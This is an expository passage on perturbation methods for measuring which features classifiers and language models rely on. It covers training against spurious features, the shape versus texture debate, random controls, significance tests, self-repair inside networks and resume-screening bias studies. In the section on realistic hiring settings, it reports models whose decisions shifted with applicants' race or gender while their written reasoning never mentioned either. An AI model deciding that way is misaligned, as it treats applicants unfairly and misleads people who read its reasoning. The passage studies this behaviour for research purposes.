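Once a score exists, developers can train models to improve it. Singla and colleagues do this with Core Risk Minimization, which adds noise outside the core regions during training and trains the network to give the right label anyway. Adding noise to every batch made the network less accurate on clean images, so they left it out of a random half of the batches. They also tried penalizing the gradient outside the core regions, to make the network less sensitive to small changes there.

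They trained a ResNet-50 in four ways, with four runs of each:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

The combined method raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. But the test adds the same type of noise to nearly the same regions as the training did, so the network may have learned only to cope with noisy backgrounds rather than to rely less on backgrounds in general.

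A network could ignore the background when it contains speckle and otherwise classify cows by the grass. It would do well on this test but still fail on a clean photograph of a cow on a beach. The training allows this solution because half of the batches contain no noise and reward the right answer regardless of what the network used to reach it.

The fall in spurious accuracy, from 12.12% to 8.97%, shows that the network did not become more tolerant of noise everywhere. It could still have learned to tolerate noise only where the training added it. Testing the trained networks on new backgrounds would help show whether it did.

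Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) provide evidence of this kind from other datasets in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They compared several training methods that use masks of the irrelevant regions. One added random noise to those regions, as in Core Risk Minimization. Another searched for the change within the mask that would most harm the network's predictions, and trained the network to withstand it. They also tried gradient penalties and combinations of methods.

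In the hardest test, each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a simple pattern that revealed the answer. In the test images, the pattern pointed to a wrong digit. Ordinary training gave 15.1% accuracy, and adding random noise to the pattern during training raised it to only 29.5%. Combining the search for damaging changes with a gradient penalty raised it to 96.9%, so the digits alone contained enough information to do the task.

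Random noise can fail in this way because it averages out. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has D spurious features, each an exact copy of the target, and one core feature that equals the target plus an error with variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every spurious feature, the weights become

core feature: K / (D + K)

all spurious features together: D / (D + K)

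With K = 10, the core feature gets 91% of the weight when there is one spurious feature, but only 10% when there are 90. The average of 90 noisy copies has a variance of 1/90, compared with 1/10 for the core feature, so it predicts the target much better. A network can recover a background's overall colour in the same way, by averaging over thousands of noisy pixels.

Results on real images were mixed. On photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, training with random noise raised accuracy on the harder class from 54.8% to 64.5% in a test that replaced the background with a constant colour. Heo and colleagues suggest that the spurious features in these photographs were fine details that noise easily destroys.

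Random noise did not help on images of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions in that dataset have a coloured patch beside them, and a model can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Accuracy in the worst-performing group was 55.9% with ordinary training and 55.2% with random noise.

The search for damaging changes did better, raising accuracy in the worst group to 64.4%. The network learned to withstand changes to the patch's pixels but still relied on the patch being there. It correctly classified 99.0% of the harmless lesions with a patch. When the researchers replaced the patch with its average colour, accuracy fell to 62.2%, though the result varied widely between runs.

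Heo and colleagues also measured RCS on six classes from Salient ImageNet, where it rose from 0.479 with ordinary training to 0.650 with the combined method, but they did not test those networks on new backgrounds. The gradient penalty alone raised RCS to 0.525 but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3% on clean images, and from 87.5% to 82.2% when strong noise covered the spurious regions. It is also unclear how far these gains extend to other images, since *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that less is known about such methods when the size and position of the core features change.

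Training on unaltered photographs avoids noise but can still fit the model too closely to the measurement. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five models on the 100 training photographs in each class with the weakest spurious features. The spurious gap fell below 5 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs did not close the gap, so the choice of photographs mattered.

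However, they stopped the retraining as soon as the gap fell below 5 points, which largely guaranteed the result. The gap can also close because a model gets worse on photographs with strong spurious features, and the retrained models were much less accurate on those photographs than the models retrained on random photographs. Reporting accuracy on both sets of photographs, before and after retraining, would show how much the gap shrank because the models improved on photographs without the spurious features.

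## Matching perturbation strength and adding controls

Suppose noise on the animal lowers a classifier's accuracy by 30 points and noise on the background lowers it by 10. The classifier may rely more on the animal, or the noise may have destroyed more of the animal than of the background. Using the same noise setting for both doesn't rule out the second explanation, because noise destroys fine detail but leaves broad areas of colour. A fair comparison needs perturbations of equal strength, and there is more than one way to define strength.

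The simplest quantity to match is area. If an image has 196 patches, with 49 on the cow and 147 on the field, blacking out 40 patches of each would remove 82% of the cow but only 27% of the field. This makes the cow look more important, because the classifier can still recognise the field from its other 107 patches. Removing 80% of each would take 39 patches from the cow and 118 from the field, and the larger black area could itself disturb the classifier (missingness bias) and make the field look more important.

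Perturbation strength is also central to a long dispute over whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or texture. Research teams have reached different answers for the same kinds of network, partly because they perturbed the two features in different ways and by different amounts.

### Putting shape and texture in conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested four convolutional networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have shape but little texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had been trained on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could explain their errors.

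The researchers therefore made images that contain both cues but in conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly, they made 1,280 such images in 16 categories. Their score ignores answers that match neither cue:

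shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, so it chose the texture in 77.9% of the answers that counted. The other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% by training it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label.

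However, the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict need not be the one its accuracy depends on in ordinary images. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the shape matches and 4 if the texture matches. In an ordinary photograph, the right category gets 7 points. Removing the texture leaves it with 3 and removing the shape leaves it with 4, and either is enough to beat categories with no points. Neither removal reduces accuracy, yet the network follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0%, and it would be 100% if the two weights were swapped.

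### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three problems with the conflict images. The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. They cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more space than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

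Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as parts of an object. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they converted the images to greyscale. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that people and three models kept:

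| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The result also depends on the task. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

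But whether the standard ResNet-50 appears to rely more on shape or texture depends on the size of the shuffling grid. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid did slightly less damage than smoothing, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid did far more. The researchers' measurements suggest they disrupted shape more severely than texture. At nearly the same settings, smoothing left 52% of the texture, measured by local contrast and fine detail, while 6-by-6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape, measured by edges and gradients.

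Shuffling also adds seams where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the original without moving any pieces. On an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the seams could account for about half of the loss. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the scores were 55% and 34%, so the seams could account for about two-thirds. The seams interrupt some of the object's edges, so part of their effect is a real loss of shape. Even so, the raw loss from shuffling on a fine grid considerably overstates reliance on shape.

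### Matching the damage

The figures of 52% and 18% are not on the same scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measures, although the object is as recognisable as before. They propose matching perturbations by how much harder they make it to tell the categories apart. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) takes four steps:

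1. Describe each image with a fixed set of numbers that record the strength of patterns of various sizes and directions in 21 overlapping regions.
2. Use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these numbers, 15 at most, that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate the separability J, which is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of the images within each category.
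4. Calculate J again for the perturbed images, with the same combinations, and compare the two:

SDI = 1 − J(perturbed) / J(unaltered)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs on images altered by blur or grid distortion, each at many strengths. Blur reduces texture, while grid distortion bends the image to disrupt its shape. At similar SDI values, all five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The researchers conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

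Matching may not be the reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the operators. They replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which leaves no seams, and used an ordinary blur that affects edges as well as surfaces. In a preliminary test with one setting of each operator and no matching, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under distortion. On average, the five kept 68% of their accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The blur also reduced one of the shape measures to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy loss attributed to lost texture may come from lost shape.

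The numbers behind the index describe fixed regions of the image, so they can change when bending moves part of an object into another region, even if the object is still easy to recognise. The SDI would then exaggerate the damage from distortion, and a distortion and a blur with the same SDI would not be equally harmful. Jiang and colleagues also measured the separability of the unaltered images on the same 800 images they had used to find the best combinations, so some of that separability may be due to chance. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the operators and on the handcrafted features behind the index.

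### Balancing the cues

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examine the conflict images and find that the two cues are often unequal. In one image, elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so the shape bias score ignores most of their answers. The score also depends only on the ratio of the two results, as relative core sensitivity does at low accuracies. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

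Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images. Half show shape cues from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and half show texture cues from ten classes that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue is the average of 1 divided by the right label's rank among the model's predictions, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the original conflict images. But the shape and texture cues come from different classes, so the 49% figure partly depends on which classes the researchers chose.

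| Design | Result for ResNet-50 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues (Geirhos and colleagues) | Texture wins 78% of the conflicts that count | Which cue decides the answer when they disagree |
| Removing one cue (Burgert and colleagues) | Keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape | How much accuracy depends on each cue, at the strengths chosen |
| Matched removal (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeps less accuracy under blur than under distortion | How much accuracy depends on each cue when the estimated damage is equal |
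| Balanced cues (Kim and colleagues) | Texture is 49% of the combined score | How well the model recognises each cue in a pure form |

These results can all be true of the same network. Conflicting cues are the more relevant test if the concern is that a spurious feature will point to the wrong answer, as when a cow stands in front of an aquarium. Removing cues is better for finding out what a model's accuracy on ordinary images depends on, but testing a single strength is not enough. Plotting the loss at several strengths shows whether one feature matters more throughout or only at particular strengths.

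### Comparing with a random perturbation

A random control perturbs the same amount of material, chosen without regard to the feature. If perturbing the feature changes no more answers than perturbing random material, the test gives no evidence that the feature is especially important.

Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, used this control with six language models that had to decide from brain scan data whether a person had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models received a list of the person's 20 most connected brain regions, called hubs. The researchers swapped 5 or 10 hubs for less connected regions, either drawing only on three brain networks linked to ADHD or choosing at random.

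Some models were very sensitive to the swaps, and Qwen3-14B changed up to 74% of its answers. But only 5 of 36 comparisons between the clinical and random swaps showed a significant difference, and swapping 10 hubs did not consistently have more effect than swapping 5. The models apparently reacted to changes in the list without giving special weight to the clinically important regions. Without the random swaps as a control, Qwen3-14B's sensitivity could have looked like evidence that it used the person's brain connections to make a diagnosis.

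The 36 comparisons could still have missed some selective reliance. They tested whether one kind of swap made the models less accurate than the other, and the models were close to guessing on this task. If the clinical swaps changed many more answers but corrected as many as they made wrong, the test would show no difference. Comparing the flip rates of the two kinds of swap would be more direct.

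With text, a paraphrase can serve as a control because it changes the words but should keep the meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, its answer changed on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is not evidence of particular sensitivity to gender.

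A control needs to change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the paraphrased share of the text from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on a question about whether patients could manage at home. Comparing a one-word gender edit with a complete rewrite would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a long edit with a one-word control would create a false one. For their controls, they instructed a language model to change almost exactly the same share of the text as the targeted edit.

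They then repeated an earlier study that had found medical language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrases, and all 5 concerned colourful language in the smaller of two models. With only 100 patient descriptions, however, the tests could have missed modest effects. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the paraphrases' effect harder to exceed.

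The direction of the changes can reveal an effect that barely shows in flip rates. Yang and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model whether 4,472 biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The shift consistently favoured "nurse", but it seldom changed an answer because it was small compared with the model's usual confidence.

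One random control may be unusual by chance, so it helps to use several. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared each targeted edit with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. Their win rate is the share of cases in which the targeted edit flips the decision more often than its 20 controls do on average, and they require it to be above 55%. But a case can only count as a win if the targeted edit flips the decision, so the win rate can't exceed the targeted edit's flip rate. An edit that flipped 30% of decisions would fail even if the controls flipped none. Subtracting the controls' average flip rate from the targeted edit's flip rate avoids this problem.

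Basu and Chakraborty also found that trivial edits, such as changed punctuation or a single synonym, flipped about 5% of decisions. Across 11 language models, changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% on average, hardly more than the trivial edits. For investment decisions it flipped 22.6%, well above what trivial edits would explain. Changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2%, fewer than the trivial edits.

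A control can match the size of the change to a model's activations. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested 116 prompts that a language model completed correctly by removing the activation direction that corresponded to the right word. The right answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with only 3 when a random direction of equal size was removed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared each feature with five random ones of similar activation strength at the same positions in the text. Matching activation strength rules out that a feature seems important only because it was strongly active.

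Random controls work less well when the feature fills most of the input. In the image with 147 patches of field, a random set of 147 patches would include about 110 from the field and 37 from the cow, so the control would also perturb most of the field, along with much of the cow. Smaller sets of patches, drawn separately from the cow and the field, give a clearer comparison.

### Reruns and repeated draws

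Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even if the prompt stays the same. If a model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An edit with no effect would appear to have a flip rate of 18%. Researchers should therefore run the original prompts twice and report how often the answers differ. In the ADHD study, two of the six models used random sampling, so some of their changes would have happened without any swap. Qwen3-14B did not use random sampling, so its 74% cannot be due to it.

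*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes how to make the same comparison when answers are longer than a single word or label. The method converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. It estimates the normal variation from repeated answers to the original prompt, then tests whether answers to the perturbed prompt differ from those answers by more than that variation.

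Rerunning a prompt shows how much the answers vary when the input stays the same. A paraphrase control is still needed to show how much they vary when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Yang and colleagues drew 10 answers per prompt and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not have a larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt.

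Averaging several answers to each question reduces the randomness in the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the uncertainty due to rerunning a model from the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, and finds that rerunning typically contributes more. In one comparison, averaging each question's results over five successive versions of a model in training raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 times its standard error.

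But repeated results for the same question are not independent. Suppose a researcher tests five paraphrases of each of 200 questions, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.8. The standard formula for clustered data multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8, or 4.2, so the 1,000 results give about as much precision as 238 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

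*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions. In the example, the measurer would draw 200 questions at random, allowing repeats, keep all five paraphrases of each, and recalculate the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a confidence interval. The same method works for images with several draws of noise each, if the measurer resamples whole images.

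### Comparing models that start with different margins

The same perturbation can flip more answers in one model than in another because the first model was already less certain of its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) addresses this in a study of how a user's suggestion changes a model's answer. An answer flips to the suggested one only if the suggestion shifts the scores by at least the original answer's lead.

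Suppose a suggestion reduces every lead by 2 points. A model whose leads on two questions are 1 and 3 will change one answer, while a model whose leads are 3 and 5 will change none, even though the suggestion affected both equally. The researchers therefore sort the questions into five groups by the size of the lead, compare flip rates within each group, and report the shift in scores as well. The same approach would help when comparing a classifier's reliance on a background before and after retraining, because retraining may also change its confidence.

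### Paired significance tests

A perturbation test produces two results for each item, so a significance test should compare them in pairs. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, and the perturbation changes 60 answers from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, but at least 9% of the answers change, and possibly more, because some wrong answers may change to other wrong answers.

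McNemar's test uses only the items that changed between right and wrong. If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, about half of those 90 changes should go each way. The statistic is

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. In other words, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tests if changes in both directions were equally likely. An unpaired test would miss the difference. If accuracy fell from 80% to 77% on two separate sets of 1,000 images, the p-value would be about 0.10.

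McNemar's test in this form detects only a change in accuracy, so if 45 answers went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the statistic would be 0. In *perturber* (2026), a study of small edits to science questions, replacing words with similar-looking ones barely changed each model's accuracy but changed around 50 of its answers.

To test reliance, the measurer can apply McNemar's test to flips instead of right answers, comparing the targeted perturbation with its random control on the same items. Suppose the targeted perturbation flips 90 of 1,000 answers, the control flips 70, and 40 answers flip under both. Then 50 answers flip only under the targeted perturbation and 30 only under the control, so the statistic is 20² / 80, or 5, and the p-value is about 0.025. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* found a much more lopsided result in the same kind of comparison. In 97 cases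 the right answer disappeared only when the researchers removed the targeted direction, and in 1 case only when they removed the random one.

Testing many features also produces some significant results by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the 36 comparisons in the ADHD study would produce up to about two significant results even if the clinical and random swaps had the same effect, so the five that Roy and Saifuddin found are weak evidence of a difference. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests, which could produce about 16 false positives, and used a correction that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results. Yang and colleagues used a stricter correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 tests in a group, each needed a p-value below about 0.004. This stricter correction makes false positives rare but also makes small effects harder to detect,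 so someone with few items would do better to choose a few features in advance than to test dozens.

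## When a small change hides real reliance

A well-controlled test can still show almost no effect for a feature that the model relies on heavily. Another feature may substitute for the removed one, or later parts of the network may compensate for its loss. The feature may also matter only in settings or cases that the test left out. These problems need different follow-up tests.

### Two cues that can each do the work

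Take a classifier that answers "cow" if it detects a cow, grass or both:

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on a beach | Cow | Cow |
| Empty pasture | Cow | No cow |
| Empty beach | No cow | No cow |

Suppose every test photograph shows a cow on grass. Removing only the grass or only the cow changes none of the model's answers, but removing both changes all of them.

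A good classifier would also give a zero for grass. The zero for the cow is the warning sign, because this classifier's answer stays the same when the cow disappears, even though the right answer changes.

Joint perturbation, which removes several groups together, can expose the problem, but the 100% flip rate means little by itself. Removing both the cow and the grass leaves nothing to recognise, so any working classifier would change its answer. A more useful test removes the grass from the original photograph and, separately, from a copy with the cow already removed. The flip rates are 0% and 100% respectively, whereas both would be 0% for a classifier that used only the cow.

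Shapley values also detect the reliance on grass. The cue added first changes the answer from "no cow" to "cow", and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each cue 0.5.

Conflict examples, in which the two cues disagree, reveal reliance only if they include the right kind of conflict. This classifier correctly labels every cow on a beach but mislabels every empty pasture, so a test that used only the beach photographs would wrongly suggest that it can ignore the background.

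Cues can combine in other ways too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the connections inside a language model as three types of logic gate. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an adder sums them. For two inputs that together produce an output of 1, the tests give these changes:

| Gate | Remove one input | Remove both | Start with neither and restore one | Shapley value of each |
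|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, so they show that a cue matters but not whether the model could work without it. Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect distinguishes the gates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference an interaction. It is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the adder.

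Twenty feature groups have more than a million combinations, so testing them all is impractical. Chen and colleagues combine removing inputs with restoring them, because restoring one input at a time finds the OR gates that removal misses. This suits a model's internals, where a researcher can restore one activation while keeping the rest of the state realistic. With images, restoring one group means showing it on an otherwise blank picture, which may confuse the classifier. Gong and colleagues remove one group that the model is known to use, then check which of the others has become more important. With 20 groups, that takes two tests for each of the other 19.

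### Several clues to the same fact

Résumés often contain this kind of redundancy. If removing the applicant's name does not change a model's decision, the model may not use ethnicity, or it may have inferred it from something else. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models could still use listed languages to help infer ethnicity and hobbies to help infer gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men got better results than those associated with Malay and Indian women.

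Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, point out that the Singapore study removed its clues in a fixed order, with languages last. When clues are redundant, the last one left gets all the credit, as the cow or the grass would in the example above. They therefore gave all 620 résumés the same language entry, English, and varied only a section on community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the subtlest clues their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%.

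That shows the information is available, but it doesn't show that the information affects hiring. When the models scored the same résumés for suitability, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

Sometimes a model has no effective backup for the removed feature. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, five models favoured female applicants, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. To find out whether a model has a backup, the measurer has to remove the other clues too, and may not know what they are. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for them in much the same way as UNMASK. Across seven models and three decision tasks, it found known effects of gender and race, and effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier manual studies had not covered.

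### Repair inside the network

Backups can also exist inside the model, which matters when the measurer perturbs components instead of inputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a certain player plays, and replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts. They then compared two quantities:

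- Direct effect: how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer.
- Total effect: how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers react.

The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers may also need what the layer produces. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would show a total effect of only about 0.3.

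Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was irregular. A model might barely compensate for losing a head on one word and overcompensate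 for losing the same head on another, so that removing it improved the prediction.

One cause is that a language model divides its internal state by a measure of the state's overall size before producing its output. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to that score, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

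The best-studied example of backup heads involves sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. Gong and colleagues report that the right name's lead over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

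The method scores each remaining head by how much its effect grows once the three main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage, but the known backups no longer stood out. The method therefore finds backups for particular heads, not just heads that react to any disturbance.

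The word "backup" suggests a part that stays idle until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already at work in the undamaged model. They had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value towards the value for a statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much other components supported the right answer. Their formula for each component is

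support = fixed part + slope × strength of the main signal

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it opposes the main signal. Suppose its fixed part is 1 and its slope is −3. Its support is then −2 when the signal is at full strength and 1 when the signal is gone. If removing the signal also takes away 5 points that the main neurons contributed directly, the total falls by only 2, because the counterweight rises by 3.

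Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the main neurons' effect. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at intermediate strengths well. Because the response follows a straight line, compensation hides about the same share of the effect at any strength, at least within the normal range of values. A weaker perturbation therefore doesn't avoid compensation, as it would if compensation started only after a complete failure.

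*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that cancellation is part of normal operation. In five of seven model families, each layer in the undamaged model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution.

To measure a component's direct contribution, researchers can remove it while holding later components at their original values. A small total effect can still be accurate. If later layers always cancel most of a component's contribution, the output depends on that component only a little. But this doesn't show that the model relies little on the feature the component reads. Removing the three name-copying heads leaves "Mary" in the sentence, where the backup heads can still read it. Changing the name in the sentence takes it away from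 all the heads at once, so when removing a component has a small effect, researchers have reason to perturb the input too.

### Reliance that appears only in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in names that suggested race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the difference in interview rates between Black and White applicants was close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. These are the results for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using details about Meta:

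| Prompt | Difference in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Company details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Company details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Company details, reasoning, accept only the top 10% | The difference returns |

The difference for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest difference across all the models and settings was 12 points. When there was a difference, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description hardly changed the result, so those phrases do not explain why these groups were favoured.

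The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

Context can reveal reliance by bringing decisions closer to the threshold. If a name lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.5, an interview rate of 99% falls only to 98.4%, but a rate of 50% falls to 38%. Chen and Xiao could see little difference in shortlisting because most of their models shortlisted every candidate. Karvonen and Marks had the opposite problem with Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone under the "top 10%" instruction, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Distance from the threshold cannot fully explain their results, because asking for reasoning also removed the difference, but it is a good reason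 to choose applicants near the threshold.

A new prompt can also create a difference that has little to do with reliance. Chen and Xiao asked models to compare résumés in pairs. When they prohibited ties, the results suggested that some groups were selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The models also strongly favoured whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. The best test therefore uses the prompt the model will receive in use, with variations in the details likely to change, even if another prompt produces a larger effect.

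### Strong reliance in a small subgroup

An average can hide reliance even when every test input is realistic. Suppose that swapping the name on 1,000 job applications has these effects:

| Applications | Number | Decisions that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior roles | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Other roles | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |

Changing the name flips half of the decisions for applicants to senior roles, but only 4.4% of decisions overall. If trivial edits flip 2% of decisions, the overall rate makes the effect look weak. Reporting the flip rate for each type of role would reveal the much larger effect for senior roles.

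A search through many subgroups will turn up some high rates by chance, so whoever runs the test should choose the subgroups in advance or confirm any high rates on new data.

Comparing average outcomes for two groups hides even more, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the White name and 443 favoured the Black name, so callback rates differed by 2.1 percentage points although the decision changed in 5.8% of pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, callback rates were 3.0 points higher for Black names, and the decision changed in 15% of pairs. Swapping one name for another of the same race might have changed some of these decisions too, so the changes may not all show reliance on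 race.

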